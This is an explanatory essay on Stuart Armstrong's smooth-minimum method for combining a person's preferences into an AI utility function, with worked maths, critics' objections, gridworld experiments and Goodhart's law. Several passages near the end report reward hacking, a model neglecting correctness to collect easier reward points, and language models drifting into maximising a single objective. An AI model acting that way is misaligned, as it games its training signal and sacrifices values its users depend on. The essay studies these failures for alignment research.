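# Stuart Armstrong's smooth-minimum method for combining a person's preferences

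## What did Armstrong propose, and for which preferences?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In 2018 and 2019 he studied how to turn one person's many preferences into a single goal that an AI system could safely pursue. His default was the obvious method, which is to give each preference a weight and add the weighted preferences together. He thought this could go wrong for some preferences, because a powerful AI that maximises the total may give up one value entirely to gain more of another. For those preferences he suggested a smooth minimum, or smoothmin, which is a score that depends mostly on whichever value is least satisfied.

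Armstrong suggested the smooth minimum in a 2019 research agenda for a much larger project. He gave it a single sentence and worded it as an option. Understanding what it applies to requires knowing what the rest of the agenda does.

### Why a utility function

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In his agenda, Armstrong constructs one such function, U_H, for one human H at one time. The outcomes include the history of the world and the states of the person, so U_H can represent preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead or being an honourable friend.

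Armstrong grants that real people do not have utility functions, but he wants to construct one anyway, mainly for stability. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes a diner who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and who would then trade the maple pie for the mousse. The diner eventually notices the circle and stops, so what he eats depends on the order in which the waiter made the offers. Armstrong expects similar pressures to push any agent that can modify itself towards a utility function. In an earlier post, *A theory of human values*, he argues that it is better to start with an adequate one than to hope that random drift ends somewhere acceptable. His other reason is that a utility function is easier than most goal structures to carry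 over to a new situation or a new agent.

The case for having U_H doesn't require building it by adding utility functions together, because a smooth minimum of several utility functions is also a utility function.

### The construction, step by step

Armstrong's method starts from partial preferences. A partial preference exists inside a person's mental model and compares two situations along one axis, with everything else held fixed. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each covers a tiny part of the world, and an AI could not learn from either one what the person would want in general.

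Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. He had co-written a paper proving that nobody can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational the agent is. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and play well, and the moves are consistent with both. Armstrong therefore decides to count certain features of the mental model as preferences. He calls this a normative assumption, meaning that the facts do not require anyone to accept it.

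At any given moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the first step is to ask questions. A long or leading question can create the preference it was meant to find, so Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals". These may take people out of their immediate surroundings ("imagine that you and your family are in space") but may not include a lengthy description that could sway them. Armstrong counts a desire for sushi that Mr Y would have had if he had walked past the restaurant, but not what he would endorse after drugs or brain surgery. He points out a drawback of this restriction in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. If someone who wants apples today wrongly believes that he will want them tomorrow, when a week of apples will in fact have left him wanting oranges, a question asked today will record his mistaken belief.

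Armstrong also weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. He reduces the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as plants being conscious, because the person's ordinary concepts may not apply there.

Next, the procedure groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group until it can rank all possible universes on its own narrow criterion. For example, fear of a mugging might become a dislike of pain, violence, violation and theft everywhere, but it would still have no bearing on unrelated things such as music.

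Then comes normalising, which is necessary because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiply all its numbers by a thousand and it describes the same preference, yet in a sum it would now swamp the others. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no method with all the formal properties one would like, and that he was using "mean-max" normalisation. This sets the average outcome to 0 and the best possible outcome to 1:

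normalised U(x) = (U(x) − mean of U) / (maximum of U − mean of U)

Suppose a preference gives four possible outcomes the scores 0, 10, 20 and 50. The mean is 20 and the maximum is 50, so the normalised scores are about −0.67, −0.33, 0 and 1.

Once the preferences are normalised to one scale, the procedure multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. The last step uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. The procedure combines these by the same method and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, which prevents loops. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower one. For example, someone's faint wish to live by an official code of conduct need not outweigh their deep love for another person.

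Armstrong also planned to try the procedure out. *Toy model piece 2* is part of a series of posts in which he began building U_H for an algorithm that stands in for a human, partly to find out whether the agenda needed changing.

### Where the sum stops and the smooth minimum starts

For contradictory preferences in general, Armstrong proposes weighting them and adding them, rather than using a smooth minimum. He expects a compromise to "appear naturally from the weighted sum". His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

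A made-up example shows how adding scores can favor a mixture. Suppose a life of pure charity scores 1 for altruism and 0 for aggression, a life of murder scores 0 and 1, and a life of charity and gaming scores 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the totals are 1, 1 and 1.5, so the mixture scores highest. This happens only because gaming satisfies much of the aggression with little loss of altruism. When two values compete for the same hours and each hour brings a constant gain, the total is highest if every hour goes to the value that gains more per hour.

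Armstrong had already run into this before he wrote the agenda. He values reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and he values reducing poverty, and he was comfortable with maximising

λ_X U_X + λ_P U_P

where U_X and U_P measure success against existential risk and poverty, and the two λs are fixed weights. If he ended up working on only one of them, that was fine, since he would be working where his effort did the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books. Here he would not accept a sum, and he "would certainly complain" if he ended up never reading again or never being generous again. He wanted something like the smooth minimum of the two, with weights that made it very likely he would do some of both over longer periods.

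He attributed the difference to the kind of preference involved. World preferences concern how the world is, such as those about existential risk and poverty, while identity preferences concern what sort of person one is, such as those about generosity and reading. A person can have both kinds about the same subject. For example, Armstrong wants some humans to understand black holes, and separately wants to understand them himself. He also counts some preferences about how one achieves a thing as identity preferences, such as winning a game by a particularly clever route. In the agenda, he gave a reason for possibly combining identity preferences by smoothmin, which was that they seemed to him more fragile than others.

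He qualified the suggestion almost at once. The agenda says that the person's own mental exchange rate between preferences should ultimately determine how they combine, which would let world and identity preferences go through the same procedure. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* explains this in more detail. It describes smoothmin as a case of strong diminishing returns to any one preference, and says that both smoothmin and the sum were attempts to formalise how people seem to make trade-offs. Ideally, the method would copy how they actually make them. An AI would estimate how much of one preference the person would give up for another, in many situations and at many levels of satisfaction, and then fit a general formula to those rates, smoothing out the noise. Brian Barry had earlier suggested something similar in moral philosophy, modelling trade-offs between principles such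 as equity and efficiency in the way economists model swaps of grapes for potatoes.

The procedure sorts preferences into two kinds because most of the exchange rates are unknown and it still has to produce an answer. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the default is to add world preferences and to combine identity preferences in a way that does not "lose too much on any of them", and that a person's meta-preferences can override both defaults. He was also cautious about identity because he was not certain that identity preferences and meta-preferences capture everything people mean by it. He worried about a future in which people hand over one mental function after another to machines until nothing of them remains, even though all their listed preferences are satisfied.

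### Is it really about identity?

Whether a preference concerns identity probably doesn't determine how it should be combined with others. Armstrong more or less concedes this in *A theory of human values*, where he writes that "the real distinction" is between preferences people would rather combine linearly and preferences they would rather combine in a smoothmin. He proposes asking people which group each basic preference should go in. On that account, "identity" is a guess about which preferences will turn out to belong in the smoothmin group.

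That guess is not very reliable. In the discussion below the same post, Armstrong argues that people would find it quite bad if lifetimes were cut by a third, a vicious totalitarian regime took over, or everyone fell into total poverty, even with a compensating gain in one of the other two respects. Lifespan, democracy and wealth are facts about the world, yet preferences about them combine in the same way as preferences about being generous and reading. He concludes that people's preferences in general look much closer to smooth minimums than to sums. The guess can also be wrong in the other direction, since someone who likes being both a chess player and a bridge player might give up chess without much regret.

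Apart from identity, the two original examples also differ in how much Armstrong controls. He controls all of his own reading but only a minute fraction of the world's poverty. If he drops reading, he loses all of it, but if he drops poverty, other people keep working on it and the world ends up with nearly as much poverty reduction as before. So he may be comfortable with the first sum only because he is one contributor among millions. An AI powerful enough to set the level of poverty for everybody would not be in that position, and it is far from obvious that Armstrong would want it to ignore poverty because existential risk offered better returns.

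The examples support only the narrower claim that a plain sum is the wrong rule for any value a person refuses to lose altogether, when the optimiser could cause that loss. Many identity preferences and many world preferences fit that description.

### Objections to the inputs

Armstrong noticed that readers had strong opinions about how to combine preferences, although he thought identifying those preferences mattered more. Two critics did object to the identification step.

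Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes often on AI alignment, objected to the agenda's generalisation step, which Armstrong had said standard machine learning should already be able to handle. Dai's counterexample was his own preference for the existence of positive conscious experiences. Extending it to all possible universes would require telling whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. That is a very hard philosophical problem, and Dai could not see how clustering similar preferences would solve it. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning was not yet up to the task. He wanted to move the difficulty to an earlier part of the agenda, on symbol grounding (working out what the concepts in a person's head refer to), which is a reasonable place for it but leaves the problem just as hard.

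Dai had raised a related worry in the discussion of *A theory of human values*. If the person were the philosopher William MacAskill, and he wanted to work out his values by doing philosophy, would the AI have to learn to do philosophy too? Armstrong answered that his system would most likely produce something MacAskill could see the point of, though it would not fit together as he would like. Armstrong was aiming for an adequate result and did not believe an optimal one existed.

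Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, was sympathetic to the project, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) he suspected that much of the work was hidden in eliciting partial preferences. To extract a preference together with the mental model behind it, an AI may already need a general ability to interpret people as having beliefs and desires, and nobody knew how to build that. Steiner compared the agenda to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and steel behave. He also distrusted the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Finally, he appealed to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that in AI research large models and computing power have tended to beat components designed by hand.

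Armstrong came closest to an answer when Lucas Perry, interviewing him for the Future of Life Institute, raised the bitter lesson. He replied that researchers who build an image classifier can check whether it works, so they can use the data to decide how much hand-tuning it needs. With human values, he said, there is no correct answer to check against. More data will not show, for instance, that a system has oversimplified what someone wants, so the designer has to guard against that by hand. I think this is a good reply to the general argument for more computing power, but it does not address Steiner's question about elicitation. On that question the two men largely agree, since Armstrong himself calls the synthesis "quite robust and doable" and the definition of partial preferences the tricky part.

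The quality of the inputs matters more for a smooth minimum than for a sum. If the grouping step splits "reading" into "reading fiction" and "reading history", a sum stays the same as long as the two parts add up to the old whole. But a minimum falls for a person who reads plenty of history and no fiction, because one of their values is now at zero. Whoever or whatever draws up the list of values therefore has a large influence on what the smooth minimum protects.

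## How does a smooth minimum trade one value against another?

For generosity and reading, Armstrong wanted to maximise "something like" this score:

score = λ_G × s_G × U_G + λ_R × s_R × U_R

s_G = e^(−U_G) / (e^(−U_G) + e^(−U_R))

s_R = e^(−U_R) / (e^(−U_G) + e^(−U_R))

U_G and U_R measure how well he is doing on generosity and reading, and the λs are weights as before. The shares s_G and s_R always add up to 1, and the lower value gets the larger share. Suppose U_G is 2 and U_R is 1. Then s_G is 0.27 and s_R is 0.73, so with both λs at 1 the score is 1.27, compared with an ordinary average of 1.5. Armstrong gave the formula without worked numbers, so this example and the calculations that follow are new.

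There are three natural rules to compare it with. One is the weighted sum. Another is the hard minimum, which takes the lowest value and ignores the rest. The third, log-sum-exp, is the more common way to write a smooth minimum. For two values it is

−ln[(e^(−U1) + e^(−U2)) / 2]

or in words, minus the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−U). With all weights at 1, the four rules give these scores:

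| Values | Sum | Hard minimum | Armstrong's formula | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.691 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.566 |

The first two rows show the effect Armstrong wanted. A sum gives the same score to a balanced life and a lopsided one with the same total, while the other three rules score the balanced life much higher.

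### A fault in the formula

The last two rows show a problem: the formula can rank an outcome lower even though neither value got worse. One value stays at 0 while the other improves from 1 to 2, yet Armstrong's score falls from 0.269 to 0.238.

With both λs at 1, the formula simplifies to

lower value + d / (1 + e^d)

where d is the gap between the two values. The second term rises to about 0.278 at a gap of 1.28 and then sinks back towards zero. So once one value leads by more than 1.28, improving it further lowers the score. Suppose nothing can raise the first value above 0, and an AI has 10 units of effort that could each raise the second value by 1. To maximise the formula as written, it would use 1.28 units and leave the other 8.72 idle.

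The formula is not concave either. With one value at 0, the score is 0.238 when the other is at 2, 0.072 at 4 and 0.015 at 6. If the formula were concave, the score at 4 would be at least 0.127, the average of the scores at 2 and 6.

Log-sum-exp has neither fault. It rises whenever any value rises, and it is concave. It is never below the lowest value, and with two values it is at most ln 2 (about 0.693) above it.

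The two formulas are closely related. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive log-sum-exp for a different problem, training a language model when the reward it should get is uncertain. In their derivation, an imagined adversary shifts probability towards the low rewards and incurs a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. Log-sum-exp is the expected reward after the shift plus this penalty.

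If equally weighted values replace equally likely rewards, the expected reward after the shift is exactly Armstrong's formula, but he leaves out the penalty. The penalty rises from 0.111 for the values 1 and 0 to 0.328 for 2 and 0, which more than makes up for the fall in his score. Since he only asked for "something like" his formula, replacing it with log-sum-exp seems a fair repair.

In the repaired version, Armstrong's shares are also the rates at which the log-sum-exp score rises with small improvements in each value. If reading has a share of 0.73 and generosity 0.27, a small gain in reading is worth 2.7 times as much as an equal gain in generosity. When the gap between the two values is d, a small gain in the lower one is worth e^d times as much as an equal gain in the higher one, which is 2.7 times at a gap of 1 and about 20 times at a gap of 3. The rule therefore commits its user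 to particular exchange rates, which a real person may or may not accept.

### Dividing a budget

The rules differ most when one value is much harder to improve than the other. Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort and spends x on the first value and y on the second, with

U1 = 0.01x and U2 = y

so a unit of effort does 100 times as much for the second value.

| Rule | Effort on first value | U1 | U2 |
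|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Log-sum-exp | 5.34 | 0.053 | 4.66 |
| Armstrong's formula | 8.68 | 0.087 | 1.32 |
| Hard minimum | 9.90 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

Maximizing the sum puts no effort into the first value, while maximizing the hard minimum gives up 9.9 points of the second value to gain 0.099 of the first. Log-sum-exp gives a result between these two. It moves effort to the first value until a little more effort on either value would raise the combined score equally, which happens when 0.01 × e^(−0.01x) = e^(−y).

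If the budget is only 2, maximising log-sum-exp puts all of it into the second value and leaves the first at zero, just as maximising the sum did. At a gap of 2, a gain in the lower value counts about 7.4 times as much, but it takes 100 times as much of the budget. The first value gets nothing until the budget exceeds ln 100, or about 4.6. A smooth minimum therefore gives extra weight to neglected values but doesn't guarantee each one a share of the budget, because improving a value may take more than the extra weight justifies.

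So whether Armstrong would get both some reading and some generosity depends on how costly each one is as well as on the rule.

### Scale, zero point and sharpness

The factor of 100 in the budget example may reflect only the choice of units. If the first value had been measured in units a hundred times smaller, U1 would equal x, and both log-sum-exp and the hard minimum would split the effort evenly. A sum also depends on units, but differently. Doubling the numbers for a value gives it more weight in a sum, whereas a hard minimum treats it as better satisfied. In the budget example, doubling the first value's numbers therefore reduces the effort spent on it under the hard minimum from 9.90 to 9.80.

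The research agenda multiplies each preference by its weight. Inside a hard minimum, a larger weight would then give a value less protection. Log-sum-exp avoids this problem because the weights can go in front of the e^(−U) terms, where a larger weight gives a value more protection.

Adding a constant to a value never changes how a sum ranks outcomes, but it can change how a minimum ranks them. In the budget example, adding 5 to U1 reduces the effort devoted to it from 9.90 to 4.95 under the hard minimum, and from 5.34 to 0.39 under log-sum-exp. So "the value doing worst" has no meaning until someone decides which level of generosity is as good as a given level of reading.

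Armstrong's mean-max normalisation sets the scale of each preference but not necessarily its zero point. It makes the gap between the average outcome and the best one equal to 1 for every preference. Adding a constant to a preference doesn't change which outcome has the highest sum, so he was free to shift the numbers up or down. In one of his toy examples, the first preference is 0 on average and 1 at best, and the second is −1 on average and 0 at best. A smooth minimum would also need a fixed zero point, and the obvious choice is to set every average to 0.

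Even that choice can give odd results. If 99 out of 100 possible outcomes satisfy a preference completely and one fails it completely, the mean is 0.99 and the failure gets a normalised score of −99. Maximising any smooth minimum would then mean giving up almost anything else to avoid that failure. That may be right for a catastrophe, but it would be absurd for a mild dislike that rarely comes up.

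Sharpness is the remaining choice. Log-sum-exp with a sharpness of k is

−(1/k) × ln[average of e^(−kU)]

A low k makes the smooth minimum behave like an average, and a high k makes it behave like a hard minimum. Hahami and colleagues prove both limits for their version, in which β corresponds to 1/k. With the budget of 10, the first value gets no effort at a k of 0.1, 5.34 units at a k of 1, and 9.45 units at a k of 10. At a k of 10, it gets 1.52 units even with the budget of 2.

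On the mean-max scale, where every average is 0, a sharpness (k) of 1 gives a value at its average level only 2.7 times the priority of one at its best possible level. A ratio of 100 to 1 would require a k of about 4.6. Armstrong's formula has no k, which is equivalent to setting k to 1, so on his own scale it would protect a lagging value much less than the examples with 6 and 0 suggest.

Engineers who combine training rewards face the same choices. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a reward for language models that blends accuracy with causal coherence, with an adjustable setting that moves the result from the larger of the two signals to the smaller. The coherence signal is usually the smaller number because of how it is computed, so moving the setting towards the minimum mostly favours coherence, even when the model is worse at accuracy.

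### The soft-maximin experiments

The experiments closest to Armstrong's proposal are in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas. "Maximin" means maximising the minimum. They cite two of Armstrong's 2017 papers, on low-impact AI and on inferring preferences, but not his smooth minimum, which they did not set out to test.

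They used four small gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of tiles, from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. In each one, an agent learns from a performance reward for finishing the task and an alignment reward for avoiding side effects:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor. When it holds two, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile, where it breaks.
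- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, which is quick but irreversible, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.
- In Doors, the agent can walk around in 10 moves, go through the doors in 6 and leave them open, or go through and close them in 8. The last is the behaviour the designers want.

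A separate score that the agent never sees, R*, combines performance with penalties for side effects: 50 points for each bottle left behind, 25 for each wall the box ends up touching, and 10 for leaving a door open.

The agents estimate the future reward of each action on both objectives, pass each estimate through a curve, and add the results. Smith and colleagues tried four curves:

- ELA: 1 − e^(−x)
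- SFELLA: the same as ELA for losses, but ln(x + 1) for gains
- LELA: 1 − e^(−x) + x
- SEBA: x for performance and −x² for alignment

ELA is another form of log-sum-exp, since both select the action with the smallest total of e^(−x). SFELLA penalizes losses as heavily as ELA does but gives more weight to large gains.

The baseline was the best method from Vamplew's work, which first brings alignment up to a threshold and only then maximises performance. Smith and colleagues ran every method in nine settings: the original rewards, then each of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. By the end of 5,000 episodes the methods had learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison uses average R* during learning, where higher is better.

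| Gridworld | Rewards | ELA | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | original | 4.61 | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| | performance × 100 | −16.27 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| | alignment × 100 | 4.00 | −4.33 | −0.21 |
| UnbreakableBottles | original | 18.07 | 27.44 | 26.40 |
| | performance × 100 | 1.88 | 27.11 | 27.41 |
| | alignment × 100 | 15.22 | 16.39 | 17.02 |
| Sokoban | original | 10.55 | 11.06 | 10.91 |
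| | performance × 100 | −1.71 | 10.86 | 9.90 |
| | alignment × 100 | 8.97 | 2.97 | 10.67 |
| Doors | original | 3.20 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| | performance × 100 | −27.93 | 4.94 | 4.01 |
| | alignment × 100 | 1.38 | 2.98 | 2.06 |

ELA, the true smooth minimum, did worst when the performance reward grew. Its curve is almost flat above 1, so large gains barely change its output, while it magnifies losses exponentially. SFELLA's results stayed steady in those tests but worsened when the alignment reward grew. Smith and colleagues had designed the curves for inputs between about −3 and 3, but the rewards in these worlds vary much more widely.

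They call SFELLA the best performer across the widest range of settings, though they also say there was no clear winner. Their claim that the threshold method did worse than the others at every scale in BreakableBottles is too strong, because in their own results it beat SFELLA there when the alignment reward was multiplied by 0.01 or by 100.

The same team later repeated the tests 100 times per condition and added a plain sum. In Sokoban with the original rewards, SFELLA's score dropped from 11.06 to −10.29, while the threshold method scored 10.76. SFELLA's earlier score was probably due largely to luck or to a setting that changed. The plain sum, the most important comparison for Armstrong's method, did badly where side effects were permanent or easy to ignore. After training, it scored 25 in Doors, which matches leaving two doors open, while SFELLA and the threshold method both scored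 43, which matches closing them. In UnbreakableBottles, where the agent can undo its mistakes, all the methods scored about the same.

Another of the team's later experiments comes even closer to Armstrong's worry about dropping a value. An agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile, and each tile drained the other resource. With a plain sum, the agent settled on one resource to avoid moving. With SFELLA or a rule equivalent to ELA, it collected both. The researchers then added gold, which never drained. When gold was worth 16 times as much as food, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on it and the ELA-type agent only 40. Log-sum-exp protects the worst-off value partly by giving little weight to further gains in the others.

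Smith and colleagues avoided a hard minimum because, with dozens of objectives, nearly every action will be slightly bad for at least one of them, so doing nothing, which scores 0, will usually win. A smooth minimum makes this less likely. An action worth −0.1 on one objective and 5 on another scores −0.1 under a hard minimum but 0.587 under log-sum-exp, so the agent acts. Where a nonlinear rule still rules out every useful action, they suggest that the agent ask a human.

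### Later tests

Pihlakas later built harder tests of balancing. One of the eight main benchmarks in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) requires an agent to keep its food and drink within a healthy range while collecting both gold and silver, with diminishing returns on each. Simple handwritten rules scored 16.82. Standard learning algorithms scored between about −173 and −183, close to the −176 of an agent moving at random, and the small language model GPT-4o-mini scored −168 in its single trial. These scores are weak evidence about balancing, because the same agents also failed when they only had to keep food within range.

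Language models can also drift away from a balance they understand. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested them on long, simple tasks with several objectives, some with diminishing returns. The models often behaved well for many steps and then began maximising a single objective. Even a well-chosen formula for combining values would be of little use in a system that stopped following it this way.

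*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the weighted sum as still the usual method in training language models, but criticises it for being sensitive to the scale of each reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a practical example of a resulting problem. A model earned points for correctness and for four kinds of good behaviour, such as keeping costs low. The behaviour points were often easier to earn and did not depend on the answer being right, so the model could neglect correctness and still score well.

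Some developers have switched to rules that penalise a low score on any one objective. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, recommends either a geometric mean or a log-sum-exp smooth minimum, because a sum can push a model to maximise one easy property by ruining another. The argument depends on how good the available compromises are. If the extremes score 1 on one property and 0 on the other, a sum picks an extreme when the best compromise scores 0.25 on both, but picks the compromise when it scores 0.7 on both.

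*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a geometric mean to train a system that ranks lists of items. It rescales each objective so that the worst list in a sampled group gets 0 and the best gets close to 1, then adds a small floor so that a zero on one objective doesn't make the whole reward zero. The zero point therefore depends on which lists are in the group. According to the paper, the method does not guarantee improvement on every objective.

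Worst-case rules have had mixed results with groups of reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues reduced reward hacking, where answers get high predicted ratings without being better, by using cautious rules such as taking the lowest prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest prediction can do worse than the average when the group is small or its models make similar mistakes. A low outlier in such a group may be an error, because the models all estimate the same thing, but in Armstrong's case the numbers represent different values, so the lowest one may be accurate.

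## Why would a minimum protect against Goodhart's law?

Armstrong also favoured minimums for a more general reason, which applies to any goal that people can't write down in full. It starts from Goodhart's law, by which a proxy, a simpler goal that stands in for the true one, tends to diverge from the true goal when someone optimises it hard. The law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

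The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, extend the term to any case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy also picks lucky noise. No inexact measure escapes this.
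- Extremal: optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship fails. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in violent winds stops being a good guide to wind damage.
- Causal: the optimiser's own action breaks the link, as when a teacher alters the grades that were supposed to measure learning.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may be a legend, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

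### Leaving something out

Armstrong worries most about a proxy that omits things people value. The philosopher Sven Neth examines this case in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), building on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every valued feature of the world requires resources, maximising such a proxy drives all the omitted features to their lowest possible level. As long as any omitted feature is above its minimum, the optimiser can take resources from it and use them to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

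In Neth's example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), the true value is x + y, and their resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, so the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. This failure comes from leaving beauty out of the objective, since maximising the plain sum x + y would have kept both.

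The case for a minimum also depends on the claim that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one component can ruin the whole. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) says that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. If the components were summed, enough extra friendship would make up for the missing fun, but under a hard minimum no amount would.

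Armstrong thinks the AI should know about this fragility, and more generally that it can learn something about people's values from their fear of Goodhart's law. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), he imagines an AI that runs a nail factory and counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. Suppose it knows only that the true goal differs from the proxy, and that errors in opposite directions are equally likely. The errors then cancel out and the AI maximises the proxy. But people usually also expect extreme maximisation of the proxy to leave them worse off than some default policy would, which rules out strange candidates for the true goal, such as "twice the pieces of metal minus the nails". The remaining errors don't cancel, so the AI no longer simply maximises the proxy.

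A reader objected that the AI could move to a different extreme policy that this restriction doesn't cover. That seems right, and it means the AI needs more specific knowledge about what people value.

### The 1,005-variable model

Armstrong had already modeled an AI with more specific knowledge in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). The AI has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and cannot go lower. It knows that people care about 5 of them. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100.

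Investment in each variable has diminishing returns. The calculations below assume that investing x in a variable sets it to √x, which matches Armstrong's figure of about 14 for an investment of 200. He also makes between 1 and 99 of the uncertain variables "stiff", meaning that they take much more investment to raise.

Armstrong compares three goals. The first is the mean of the 5 known variables. With this goal, the AI invests 200 in each and leaves the other 1,000 variables at zero, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict.

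The second goal is the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about. An uncertain variable has a 1 in 10 chance of being one of them, so it gets a tenth of the weight of a known one. With one stiff variable, the AI raises each known variable to about 8.2 and each ordinary uncertain variable to 0.82. The expected mean is 1.17, compared with 0.67 under the first plan. (Armstrong reports about 0.13 for the second plan, roughly the result of dividing by 1,005 instead of 105.) But the stiff variable stays close to zero, and Armstrong objects that stiff variables very likely include things people care about.

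The third goal is the expected minimum of the 105 variables. The AI now raises all the ordinary variables, known and uncertain, to the same level, since raising one above the rest would gain nothing. How much effort it puts into the stiff ones depends on how likely they are to matter.

Armstrong says that the AI mostly invests in the other variables when few are stiff, and that once there are about 40 stiff variables, it has to treat the goal as the minimum of all 1,005 variables. This result doesn't follow from his description of a stiff variable as one that needs 40 times the investment to reach the same value. With square-root returns, the AI would fully protect even a single stiff variable, because doing so lowers the others by only about 2% and removes a 10% chance of a minimum near zero.

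The switch does appear, at 39 stiff variables, if a stiff variable yields one fortieth of the value for the same investment. It then needs 1,600 times the investment to reach the same value. On that reading, the third goal gives these results:

| Stiff variables | Chance that none matters | Level of ordinary variables | Level of stiff variables | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
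| 10 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 99 | under 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Protecting every variable means giving up much of the ordinary ones, which fall from 0.99 to 0.12 as the number of stiff variables goes from 1 to 40. Armstrong calls this behaviour "much more conservative" and closer to what people would want. That depends on how fragile value is. If people could tolerate losing a few of the 105 variables, they would be giving up nearly 90% of everything else for very little benefit.

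The first row shows a different weakness. With one stiff variable, the AI accepts a 10% chance of neglecting something people care about, because raising that variable to the common level would lower all the others from 0.99 to 0.62. An expected minimum is still an average over possibilities, so an AI that maximises it will risk neglecting a value that is likely enough to be unimportant. This gives little protection to someone who does care about the stiff variable.

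### A softer minimum in the same model

Armstrong adds that the strict minimum isn't necessary. A soft-min would also work, he writes, and would "allow the utility-maximiser to take less conservative tradeoffs". He gives no calculation. With 40 stiff variables, and log-sum-exp as the soft-min, the results depend heavily on its sharpness:

| Goal | Known variables | Ordinary uncertain variables | Stiff variables |
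|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
| Soft-min, sharpness 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Soft-min, sharpness 10 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Armstrong's remark holds up well at a sharpness of 10. The stiff variables reach three quarters of their level under the strict minimum, while the ordinary uncertain ones are more than five times higher. At a sharpness of 1, which his formula for reading and generosity implies, the stiff variables get almost nothing under the soft-min. The gap between an ordinary and a stiff variable is only about 1, so the stiff one counts 2.7 times as much but is much harder to raise.

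The model's third goal differs from its first both by including the uncertain variables and by replacing the mean with a minimum. An AI that maximised the minimum of only the 5 known variables would invest 200 in each and ignore the rest, just as it did for their mean. Once the goal includes the uncertain variables, the AI would invest in the ordinary ones even if it maximised a mean. The minimum adds protection for the variables that take a lot of resources to raise.

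The method therefore depends on a good list. Armstrong notes that the model gives the AI its 1,000 candidates, and that an AI might suspect people care about something without knowing whether they want more or less of it. He suggests generating candidates by examining human minds, but says this may be difficult. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he still expects the problem to remain wherever key variables are missing. One reader of the 2018 post doubted that any AI could account for so many variables while optimising.

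The model also leaves out the worst kind of proxy failure, in which optimizing the proxy makes the world worse than it was. Even the crudest proxy cannot do this in the model, because every variable starts at its lowest level. Neth shows that it would happen if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition describes real life much better than a start from zero, since people already have some friendship and fun to lose.

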